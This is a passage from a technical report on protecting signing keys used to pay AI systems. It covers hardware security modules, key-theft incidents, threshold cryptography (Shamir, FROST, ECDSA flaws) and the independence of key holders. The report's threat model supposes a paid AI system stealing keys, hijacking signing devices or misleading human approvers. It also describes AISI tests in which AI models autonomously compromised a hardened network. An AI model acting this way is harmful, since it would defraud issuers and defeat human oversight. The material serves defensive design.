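Each signature in Ganesan's design also includes a counter that only goes up. If a recipient sees the same number twice, or a lower one, it treats the key as cloned and revokes it. Serial numbers on signed payments could reveal cloned keys in the same way if the HSM assigned the numbers. A thief using a copied key would eventually use the same number as the real device, and the verifier would find two different payments with that number.

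Ganesan has not built the system, so there are no measurements of how well it works. From reports of five real incidents, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two. The paper's scope excludes attackers with administrator control of a developer's machine and approvers who knowingly approve something harmful. Like Sambrook and Sovio, Ganesan lists approval fatigue as an open problem.

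### The Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to sign login tokens, the records an email server uses to identify who is logged in. Because the group had the real key, the signatures were genuine but unauthorised. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts around the world. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

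Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after one replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let it open business and government mailboxes as well. An issuer with separate keys for small and large payments would run the same risk if its verifier didn't check which key had signed which payment.

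Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day the department saw alerts from a rule it had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence, and it contacted Microsoft. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, and the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing, which suggests that they had lost their access. The company then investigated 46 possible explanations, including a secret quantum computer and an insider who stole the key when it was created. It published a likely explanation, which it later corrected because it had found no evidence for it. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

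Microsoft has since moved these signing keys into HSMs and automated their replacement. An HSM would have prevented some ways of stealing the key, such as copying it from a computer's memory. But nobody knows how the thieves got the key, so it is unclear whether an HSM would have stopped them.

### Flaws in the hardware

Researchers have also found ways to extract keys from secure hardware or avoid needing them. In 2017 a team found that a software library in Infineon chips had been generating weak RSA keys for years. An attacker could calculate some of the signing keys from their public verification keys, without touching the chip. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards. In a payment scheme, a flaw like this would let an attacker forge valid signatures, however carefully the owner protected the device.

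In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of the cryptocurrency hardware company Ledger, presented flaws in the firmware of one manufacturer's hardware security module. The flaws let them extract all of the module's keys over a network without logging in, and install altered firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer released a fix.

Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published an attack on YubiKey 5 security tokens in September 2024. He could recover the signing key by measuring the radiation from the chip while it signed. The attacker needs physical possession of the token, costly equipment and considerable skill. The flaw was again in an Infineon library, and it also affected a small HSM from YubiKey's manufacturer. It went unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 security certifications. Owners couldn't update the firmware on their YubiKeys, so the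 only complete fix was to buy new ones.

An issuer can reduce these risks by locking devices away, installing updates and spreading key shares across devices from different manufacturers. The last precaution fails if the manufacturers buy the same chip, as many did from Infineon.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of ordinary processors, have a worse recent record against physical attacks. A TEE encrypts its memory and keeps the computer's operating system out. It can also provide an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. These features appeal to anyone who wants to run the payment checks next to the key. Ganesan's scale of hardware protection ranks TEEs above dedicated security chips because a TEE isolates the agent's code as well as its keys.

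In October 2025, three groups of academic researchers published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to a server so that the attacker could place a device between the processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two. TEE.fail worked on recent servers with Intel and AMD processors and extracted keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected program look like a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their products to stop physical attacks of this kind.

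Someone who rents a TEE in a data centre therefore has to trust everyone who can open the server. An issuer could avoid this by keeping the server in its own locked room, but an HSM in the same room would usually be better, because it is built to resist physical tampering.

### The computers around the device

An HSM signs any request it accepts, so its safety depends on the computers that can send it requests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, gives reason to doubt that such computers are secure. It describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. An AI model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended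 network only that April.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. The network's protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, measures an issuer might well choose for the computers around its HSM.

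AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One important Windows protection was also off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

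The setup error makes the test more relevant to signed payments, because an AI system that works for its developer often already has access to some of the developer's internal computers and doesn't have to break in from outside. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, since an issuer would presumably watch its signing computers closely. Even so, an attack that costs $168 can be repeated many times, and the defenders have to notice every attempt. An issuer that wants its scheme to work with very capable systems should assume that the payee could control any networked computer that can reach the HSM.

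### Signing offline

Haigh advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and a signing computer needs very little. In offline signing, the issuer attaches the HSM to a computer with no network connection and keeps that computer in a safe or a locked room. Staff prepare the payments on an ordinary computer and carry them across as printed codes or on a disc. The offline computer displays each record, people compare it with their own copy of the decision, and the HSM signs. The staff then carry the signatures back.

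An attacker on the network can't request signatures at will from such a system. They can still slip a false record into the batch, so the comparison in the locked room must use a copy of the decision that didn't pass through the same computer. Malicious software can also cross the gap on the disc. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iranian uranium centrifuges on USB drives even though those systems had no internet connection. Printed codes are safer because they hold little data and people can inspect them, but software updates are too large for them.

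Having people check payments takes far longer than signing them. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a small security chip took about a third of a second per signature, so it could sign 1,000 payments in about six minutes. If two people each spend a minute checking every payment, checking the same batch takes 33 hours of work. The delay matters most if the issuer pays every copy of an AI system separately, as *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends. The HSM could sign a single list of all 1,000 payments, which would save some handling, but people might then check the total and skim the rest.

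If an AI system discounts future money at 10% a year, a week's delay lowers a payment's value by only about 0.2%. Missed sessions are more serious. If the issuer often cancels because someone is ill or can't open the safe, the payee has reason to doubt that it will be paid at all. In Bostrom's example, even a few percentage points of doubt could lead a system to steal.

An issuer could combine both methods. Once a week, staff would use the offline key to sign a permission for a second key in a networked HSM, valid for seven days and up to $2,000 a day. The second key would sign small payments immediately, and the offline key would sign large ones and any change to the cap. An attacker who took over the networked HSM could collect at most $14,000 before the permission ran out, as long as the redeemer enforced the limits and staff checked the payment log before renewing the permission. A weekly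 session of an hour or two might then be enough for the offline signing.

The offline computer shifts much of the risk from the network to the people in the room. Anyone who can open the safe, start the computer and log in to the HSM can sign whatever they like, so the issuer has to make sure that no one person can do all three.

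## Splitting the signing key among several people

Putting several locks on a safe stops one person from opening it alone, but the number of locks needed grows quickly with the number of people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no five, must be able to open a cabinet. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks, and each person keeps one number that is no longer than the secret itself.

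### Shamir's secret sharing

Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose an issuer wants to split the secret 7 among three key holders so that any two can recover it. It picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which equals 7 at x = 0. It calculates modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 17. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10, holder 2 gets f(2) = 13 and holder 3 gets f(3) = 16.

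Holders 1 and 3 can work out the line from their two shares. It rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, or 3 per step, so its value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

Threshold signing uses the same calculation in another form. Each participating holder i multiplies their share by a weight λᵢ, and the weighted shares add up to the secret. The weight is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j, so it depends only on who takes part. For holders 1 and 3, λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, so λ₁ = 10 and λ₃ = 8. The weighted shares add up to 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret.

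Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the issuer chose the slope at random, the share makes no secret more likely than any other, and no amount of computing power changes that. In ordinary arithmetic, a holder who knew that the slope was a positive whole number could tell that the secret was below 10.

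For a threshold of t, the issuer uses a polynomial with t − 1 random coefficients instead of the line. Real keys need a prime with more than 75 digits.

### The danger of reassembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir wrote that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret.

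That is true only while the device is idle. During signing it holds the whole key, and a program hidden in it could save a copy. The thief would then never need the cards again. An AI system that had taken over the device would only have to wait for the next payment. Replacing the device with an HSM makes the theft harder, but the key's security then depends on one device again. Secret sharing on its own is better suited to backups, such as the cards that restore an HSM's wrapping key, because people rarely need to combine the pieces.

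In threshold signing, each holder's device uses its share to compute one part of the signature. Anyone can then add the parts together. The shares stay on the devices, and no computer ever has the whole key, so an attacker has to break into at least t devices.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

If one person, whom cryptographers call a trusted dealer, generates the key and hands out the shares, that person has held the whole key. The holders have to trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards, and they can't check the deletion. In distributed key generation, the holders create the shares together without a dealer.

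The method needs a way to publish evidence about a secret number without revealing it. In a toy version, everyone agrees on the base g = 8 and replaces each power of 8 with its remainder after division by 103. The 17th power of 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so exponents matter only modulo 17, like the shares above. A signing key s = 7 then has the verification key Y = 8^7, which leaves a remainder of 72. Anyone can recover 7 from 72 by trying all 17 exponents, but real systems use elliptic curves with more than 10^75 possible exponents. For those curves, no published method can recover the signing key on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

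Three holders can then generate a 2-of-3 key as follows:

1. Each holder secretly picks a random line. Holder 1 picks 2 + 5x, holder 2 picks 9 + x and holder 3 picks 13 + 14x.
2. Each holder publishes g raised to the two numbers in their line. Holder 2 publishes 8^9 = 76 and 8^1 = 8.
3. Each holder privately sends every other holder one point on their line. Holder 1 receives 9 + 1 = 10 from holder 2 and 13 + 14 = 27, or 10, from holder 3. Holder 1's own line has the value 7 at x = 1.
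4. The recipients check each point against the published numbers. Holder 2's point passes because 8^10 and 76 × 8 both leave a remainder of 93.
5. Each holder adds up their points. Holder 1 gets 7 + 10 + 10 = 27, so holder 1's share is 10.

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, the line from the earlier example, but none of the holders ever sees it. To find the verification key, they multiply together the first number each of them published and take the remainder, so 64 × 76 × 30 gives 72.

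All the holders must see the same published numbers, and they must stop if the numbers they see differ. Each must also prove that they know the secret behind their first published number. Otherwise, the last holder to publish could choose a number that cancels out everyone else's and end up knowing the whole key.

### Signing with FROST

Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold signatures) in 2020. It lets several people share the signing in a scheme that Claus Schnorr devised in the 1980s. To sign a record m, a single Schnorr signer chooses a random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = g^r. The signer then hashes R, the verification key Y and the record to get a challenge c, and uses the signing key s to compute z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone can check that g^z = R × Y^c, which holds because both sides equal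 g^(r + cs). The nonce hides the signing key, because without r in the sum anyone could divide z by c and get s.

FROST divides both r and s among the holders. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol in detail and is RFC 9591 in the series that documents internet protocols. A computer called the coordinator passes messages between the holders in two rounds.

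In round 1, each participating holder i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.

**Round 2.** The coordinator sends every participant the record and the full list of commitments, B. Each holder then computes:

- a binding factor for every participant, ρᵢ = H₁(Y, m, B, i)
- the group commitment R, which is the product of Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ over all participants
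- the challenge c = H₂(R, Y, m)
- their own response zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ × ρᵢ + λᵢ × sᵢ × c

H₁ and H₂ are hash functions that produce numbers in the range of the exponents. The coordinator adds the responses to get z and publishes the signature (R, z). The signature is valid because the weighted shares λᵢ × sᵢ add up to s, even though each holder multiplies their own share separately.

The table shows the toy example worked through for holders 1 and 3. The nonces, binding factors and challenge are arbitrary here. In practice, the nonces are random, and the hash functions produce the binding factors and challenge.

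| Symbol | Meaning | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sᵢ | Key share | 10 | 16 |
| λᵢ | Weight | 10 | 8 |
| dᵢ, eᵢ | Secret nonces | 5, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Dᵢ, Eᵢ | Commitments | 14, 64 | 79, 9 |
| ρᵢ | Binding factor | 3 | 2 |
| zᵢ | Response when c = 5 | 1 | 10 |

Here R = 93 and z = 1 + 10 = 11. The verifier computes 8^11 and 93 × 72^5, which both leave a remainder of 23. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 10 would have produced the same signature, so the verifier needs only the verification key 72 and can't tell that two people signed. One version of FROST produces signatures that can be verified with ordinary software for Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type scheme.

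The binding factors prevent an attack that worked on earlier schemes. An attacker who controlled one holder could open many signing sessions at once, wait for the honest holders' commitments and then choose its own so that the challenges in those sessions added up to the challenge for some other record. Adding the responses gave a valid signature on that record, which no honest holder had seen. In FROST, the record and everyone's commitments determine how each nonce enters the response, so responses from different sessions can't be added to forge a signature this way. This matters for payments because an AI system doing a lot of paid work would give an attacker many simultaneous sessions.

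The coordinator never learns a share, but it chooses what to send out for signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each holder's device check the content so that it doesn't sign arbitrary messages. The devices can do this because FROST normally gives each of them the whole record, whereas many HSMs receive only a hash. Each device could then refuse a payment above the daily cap.

One holder can spoil a signature by sending a wrong response. The coordinator can identify that holder by checking each response against the holder's public number Yᵢ = g^sᵢ, and can then start again with someone else. If a holder doesn't reply, the coordinator has to notice and replace them. An issuer that keeps its signing computers offline also has to carry data across the gap several times per holder: the commitments out, the record and the list in, and the response out. The 2020 paper lets holders prepare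 batches of commitments in advance, which saves one of these trips.

### What happens when someone reuses a nonce

Suppose the single signer with the key 7 uses the nonce 10 twice. A challenge of 5 gives z = 11, and a challenge of 2 gives z = 7. Anyone who sees both signatures can recover the key by subtracting one equation from the other, which removes the nonce and leaves 4 = 3 × s modulo 17, so s = 7.

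A FROST holder signs with three secret numbers, two nonces and a share. An attacker who has three responses made with the same pair of nonces can normally solve for all three numbers. The attacker then needs t − 1 other holders' shares to recover the whole key.

Ordinary Ed25519 signers avoid accidentally reusing a nonce by calculating it from the key and the message. This is dangerous within a group, because a dishonest holder could ask the group to sign the same record again and send different commitments, which would change the challenge while the honest holder's nonces stayed the same. Connolly and colleagues therefore require 32 bytes of fresh randomness for each nonce, mixed with the holder's share in case the random number generator is faulty. The device must delete the nonces after one use. A device restored from a backup made between the two rounds could also reuse old nonces, so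 holders should back up their shares without the nonces.

### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Bitcoin and Ethereum adopted another signature scheme, ECDSA, so much cryptocurrency custody software has to produce ECDSA signatures. The main part of an ECDSA signature is (h + r × s)/k, where h is the hash of the record, s is the key, k is a nonce and r is a public number computed from the nonce.

The division makes the formula hard to compute from separate pieces. If two holders have pieces k₁ and k₂ of the nonce, they can't get 1/(k₁ + k₂) by adding 1/k₁ and 1/k₂. The formula also multiplies the secret 1/k by the secret s. When two people multiply sums of secrets, (a₁ + a₂) × (b₁ + b₂), they need terms such as a₁ × b₂, whose factors belong to different people, and neither may reveal theirs.

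Many protocols solve this with Paillier encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Holder 1 encrypts a₁ and sends it to holder 2, who multiplies the encrypted number by b₂ and adds a random number. Holder 1 decrypts the result, which differs from holder 2's random number by exactly a₁ × b₂. Neither holder has learned the other's secret. But a dishonest holder could send a badly formed encryption key or a number outside the permitted range and learn something from the reply. Each holder must therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a number has the right form without revealing it.

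NIST's *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023), a set of workshop slides, lists the main protocols by their designers' initials and year. Lindell17 is for two parties. GG18 and GG20, by Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder, allow larger groups, as do CMP20 and CGGMP21. All five use Paillier encryption. DKLs18 and DKLs19 instead use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the recipient reads one without the sender learning which. Other designs replace Paillier with encryption based on class groups, a structure from number theory. At NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026), a workshop on threshold cryptography, teams previewed new versions of CGGMP and two class-group schemes.

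### Flaws that let one holder take the whole key

In August 2023 researchers at Fireblocks, a cryptocurrency custody company, disclosed a set of flaws they called BitForge. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2023) described four attacks in which one corrupted party extracts the whole key. Depending on the protocol and software, the attacker had to take part in a million signatures, 256, 16 or one. An issuer signing 1,000 payments a week would take about 19 years to reach a million signatures but would pass 256 in its first week.

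GG18 and GG20 lacked a zero-knowledge proof that one of the numbers a holder supplied was well formed. According to Fireblocks, programmers who followed the published protocols exactly would still have produced vulnerable software. The Lindell17 flaw came from wallets that departed from the paper and mishandled failed signatures, each of which could expose a little of the key. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects.

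The fixes were to add the missing proofs and to handle failed signatures as the paper required. Fireblocks said its own protocols already included the proofs. That claim helps it sell them, but other companies confirmed the flaws by fixing them. SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover BitForge vulnerability impacting multiple crypto wallets* (2023) reported that Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had fixed them before the announcement.

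The security company Verichains (2023) disclosed three more attacks that month, under the name TSSHOCK. Some software converted lists of numbers to text before hashing, but two different lists could produce the same text, so a malicious holder could choose between them after seeing the hash. Other software had weakened a proof to save time. One project repeated a step of the proof once instead of 128 times, which made the proof easy to fake by trial and error. In most of the affected software, one malicious holder could extract the key after only one or two signatures without the other holders noticing.

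Auditors missed the danger in several audits. An auditor reported the ambiguous conversion in a popular library in 2019 but rated it low severity, and the first fix was incomplete. By August 2023, only some projects had fixed their software. Verichains advised users to generate new keys after installing a fix, because an attacker might have stolen the old ones without leaving a trace.

The problem continued after 2023. THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Independent operators run its nodes, the computers that jointly sign transactions, and about two-thirds of a vault's nodes must sign, for example 12 of 18. On 15 May 2026 an attacker drained about $10.7 million from one of the network's five vaults. THORChain (2026) traced the theft to an operator who had joined two days earlier and exploited a weakness in the network's GG20 signing.

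THORChain said in its later analysis that the attacker had combined three low-severity flaws that had been in the code since the network's early use of GG20. Blockchains secured by a different signature scheme, such as Solana, were not exposed. Blockworks reported that an outside researcher had found THORChain running an old copy of the signing library without the original project's later security patches. Verichains had listed THORChain as fixed in 2023, but fixing the encoding had not removed the other weaknesses.

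In all these cases a t-of-n threshold had in effect become 1-of-n. An AI system that controlled one holder's device could have taken the key without deceiving anybody else. An issuer that designs its own payment record can avoid the complications of ECDSA by choosing a Schnorr scheme. Schnorr software can have bugs too, but it needs fewer proofs, so there are fewer places for this kind of mistake. If the issuer pays through a ledger that accepts only ECDSA, it needs a current, thoroughly reviewed protocol and someone to install the patches.

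### Threshold signatures and multisignatures

An issuer can also avoid joint signing by using a multisignature. Each holder has their own complete key, and the verifier accepts a payment if enough of the listed keys have signed it. For a 5-of-9 scheme with Ed25519 signatures, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Threshold signature | Multisignature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature data | 64 bytes | 320 bytes |
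| Signatures to check | 1 | 5 |
| What outsiders see | One verification key | Nine keys, the threshold and which five signed |
| Replacing a holder | New shares, same verification key | A new list of keys for every verifier |
| Holder's device | Must run the joint protocol | Any device that can sign |

The extra 256 bytes are trivial for a foundation that redeems a few payments a day, but they matter more on a ledger that charges for data and computation.

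An attacker can learn from a multisignature how many holders must sign and which keys are active, and may be able to match the keys to people. But under a 5-of-9 rule, the payee and the public can also see that five separate keys approved the payment. A threshold signature doesn't show this, so an issuer could advertise a 5-of-9 rule while one employee kept the whole key, and the signatures would look the same as if five holders had signed. A threshold signature also hides who approved a payment, which protects the holders from pressure but makes it harder to hold any of them responsible.

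With a threshold signature, the issuer can add a holder without telling any verifier, because, as Shamir noted, a new share is just another point on the same polynomial. Removing a holder is harder, because the old share keeps working until its owner destroys it or the other holders replace all of theirs. With a multisignature, the issuer removes a holder by deleting one key from the verifier's list. A foundation that verifies payments can update its list easily. If the payments are points, however, the AI system is the verifier, and the list may be part of what it learned to value. A threshold signature then has a large advantage, because its single verification key can stay the same when staff change.

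Multisignatures are much simpler to build. Each holder can use an ordinary HSM, and the nine devices can come from different manufacturers and even use different algorithms. No BS Bitcoin's *Verichains Discovers Critical Key Extraction Attacks in TSS for MPC Wallets* noted that the TSSHOCK flaws did not affect Bitcoin's multisignatures, where holders exchange no secret calculations that one of them could exploit. A multisignature is probably the better choice for vouchers that a foundation redeems. The verifier must count distinct keys, or one holder could submit the same signature five times.

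### What the security proof promises

Cryptographers define the security of a threshold scheme with an extended version of the game for ordinary signatures:

1. The attacker corrupts a set of at most t − 1 holders. It learns their shares and controls what their devices send. It may also control the coordinator.
2. It asks the remaining, honest holders to help sign any records it likes, in as many simultaneous sessions as it likes.
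3. It outputs a record m and a signature. If it has corrupted k holders, it wins when the signature is valid and fewer than t − k honest holders have given a response for m.

The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of forging a signature. In a 3-of-5 scheme with two corrupted holders, the attacker needs to deceive only one honest holder into approving the record. The resulting signature doesn't count as a forgery, because three holders took part. Stolen shares and deceived holders therefore count towards the same threshold.

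The security proof for FROST assumes that the holders generated and distributed the shares securely and that the hash functions behave like random functions. It also assumes that nobody can compute a signing key from its verification key, which a large quantum computer could do.

The game's result can depend on when the attacker chooses which key holders to corrupt. Under static corruption, it must choose them all before the signing starts, whereas under adaptive corruption it can watch the holders at work and use what it learns to choose the next one. An AI system that collects payments for months before it attacks would be an adaptive attacker.

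Adaptive security is harder to prove. At the January 2026 workshop, Elizabeth Crites presented a possible attack on a wide range of threshold Schnorr schemes, including every variant of FROST. The attack would be practical if a certain mathematical search problem were easy, but nobody knew at the time whether it was. According to NIST's summary of her talk, FROST has a proof of full adaptive security under the assumptions that a closely related problem is hard and that the attacker uses only certain kinds of calculation. Without those assumptions, the proof covers only attackers who corrupt about half as many holders. Other teams presented modified schemes with stronger proofs, though one of these schemes needs a third round.

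*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires submissions to have provable security against holders who actively cheat, but only "technically-argued" security against adaptive corruption.

For a small group, the gap between static and adaptive security hardly matters, because a static attacker can guess in advance which holders an adaptive one would choose. A 5-of-9 scheme has 126 possible sets of four holders, so the guess is right with probability at least 1/126. An adaptive attacker is therefore at most 126 times as likely to succeed as the static proof allows, and that chance is still negligible. A 51-of-100 scheme has about 10^29 possible sets of 50, so the same argument guarantees almost no security.

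Both kinds of proof assume that an attacker will corrupt at most t − 1 holders over the whole life of a set of shares. Whether that is true depends on the holders and their devices, and the proofs do not make it more likely. An attacker who steals one share in March and another in October can use them together, unless the holders replaced their shares in between.

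## How many key holders, and how independent

Raising the threshold t makes it less likely that an attacker will corrupt enough key holders to sign, but fewer absent holders or lost shares are then enough to stop the issuer from signing. Adding holders can ease both problems, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

### Theft against lockout

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of compromising any one holder during a year, by stealing the share or deceiving the person, and that each holder's fate is independent of the others'. The probability that the attacker gets at least t of the n holders is

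P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = t to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. In a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 5%, the chance of exactly three compromised holders is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Four or five add another 0.003%, so the total is about 0.12%.

The same formula gives the chance that the issuer can't sign, which happens when at least n − t + 1 holders are unavailable. The table assumes that each of five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable.

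| Rule | Attacker can sign | Issuer cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The two columns measure different things. A holder who is ill this week can sign next week, so most failures to sign only delay a payment. Lockout is permanent and requires holders to lose their shares for good. Stolen shares accumulate. If attackers compromise 5% of holders a year and nobody replaces the shares, after five years each holder has a 23% chance of having been compromised, and the chance that at least three of the five have been is 8%. Replacing the shares every year would reduce the three-holder risk to about 0.6% over the same period.

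Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 lowers both risks from 0.12% to about 0.003%. But the chance that at least one holder is compromised rises from 23% to 37%. That matters if the signing software has a flaw like the ones in GG18 and GG20, which let a single dishonest holder extract the whole key.

### When holders fail together

Adding a 1% chance of one fault that exposes every holder at once, such as a malicious update to software they all use, raises the risk of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. That is nearly ten times as high as before. Switching to a 5-of-9 scheme or requiring all five holders to sign would only lower the risk to 1.0%, because no threshold protects against a fault that exposes everyone.

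*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets in which AI agents hire and pay one another, describes a similar limit for panels of AI evaluators that decide by majority vote. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, a panel of n evaluators is equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, nine evaluators are equivalent to about 3.5, and a hundred to fewer than five. If each evaluator is wrong with probability e, adding members may never bring the panel's error rate below ρe, which is 1% for e = 5%. These figures don't carry over directly to key holders, who are people applying a threshold rule, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for them.

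It is easier to look for what holders have in common. *MIRROR* (2026), a protocol that sends messages between AI agents along several routes, sorts the routes into groups that share a provider or some other dependency. Five routes split 2, 2 and 1 among three providers can withstand the takeover of any one provider. In a t-of-n signing scheme, a group of holders with a shared dependency must have fewer than t members, or one fault could expose enough shares to sign. It must also have no more than n − t members, or one outage could stop signing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both rules limit a group to two holders.

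The same holders fall into different groups depending on what they share. The table shows an example with five holders and a threshold of three.

| What holders share | How one fault spreads | Grouping | Faults needed to reach three holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | One administrator account controls all staff computers | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Device vendor | A flaw in a chip exposes the shares | 3, 1, 1 | 1 |
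| Interface that displays payments | Everyone sees the same false record | 5 | 1 |
| Outside adviser | Clients follow the same bad advice | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| AI assistant | It misjudges the payee's work in the same way for all its users | 4, 1 | 1 |

This issuer has spread its holders across three employers, yet a single fault in the interface would be enough to deceive all five. An attacker can also combine faults, for example by using one employer's network to reach two holders and one bad adviser to reach a third. Grouping works only if the issuer knows every dependency. *MIRROR* calls measuring correlation in real deployments an open problem, and its experiments ran all the routes over one shared system.

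The AI assistant may be the hardest dependency to remove. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on committees of language models that approve changes to computer systems, models can fail identically if they come from the same family or use the same prompt template or document collection. Different model families may still share training data. If the holders ask an assistant that runs on the same model as the payee to summarise the payee's work, they may all get a misleading account from a system with the payee's goals.

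Using different products doesn't prove that key holders are independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which is about committees of AI agents, draws this lesson from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that their mistakes won't coincide. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Similarly, five careful key holders might all misread the same confusing payment record.

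### The Ronin bridge theft

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the blockchain used by the video game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022, hackers obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The loss was valued at about $622 million (Fortune, 2022).

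According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, so a hacker who took over the whole company should have been one signature short. The fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had authorised Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf, after the company asked for help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the authorisation.

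Ronin's *Back to Building* traces the break-in to one employee who fell for a targeted phishing attack. From there the hackers reached the company's four validators and used the old authorisation to get the DAO's signature. The largest group had four members on paper, just within the limit for a 5-of-9 scheme, but the old authorisation effectively gave it a fifth.

Ronin said it had chosen a threshold of five signatures because some validators were falling behind the blockchain, and a higher threshold would have blocked withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped these hackers. But if each validator were independently unavailable 5% of the time, an 8-of-9 scheme would be unable to approve withdrawals 7% of the time, compared with 0.003% for a 5-of-9 scheme.

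Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to increase it to 21, and eventually to more than 100. But the hackers would have had to break into five organisations if the nine validators had been run by separate operators, with no leftover permissions. A hundred validators would be no safer if one company could sign for most of them. An issuer therefore needs to list who holds the shares and everyone who can obtain a signature from each device, including people with temporary permission.

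The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and nothing else limited the loss once the threshold failed.

### The cryptographers' lost key

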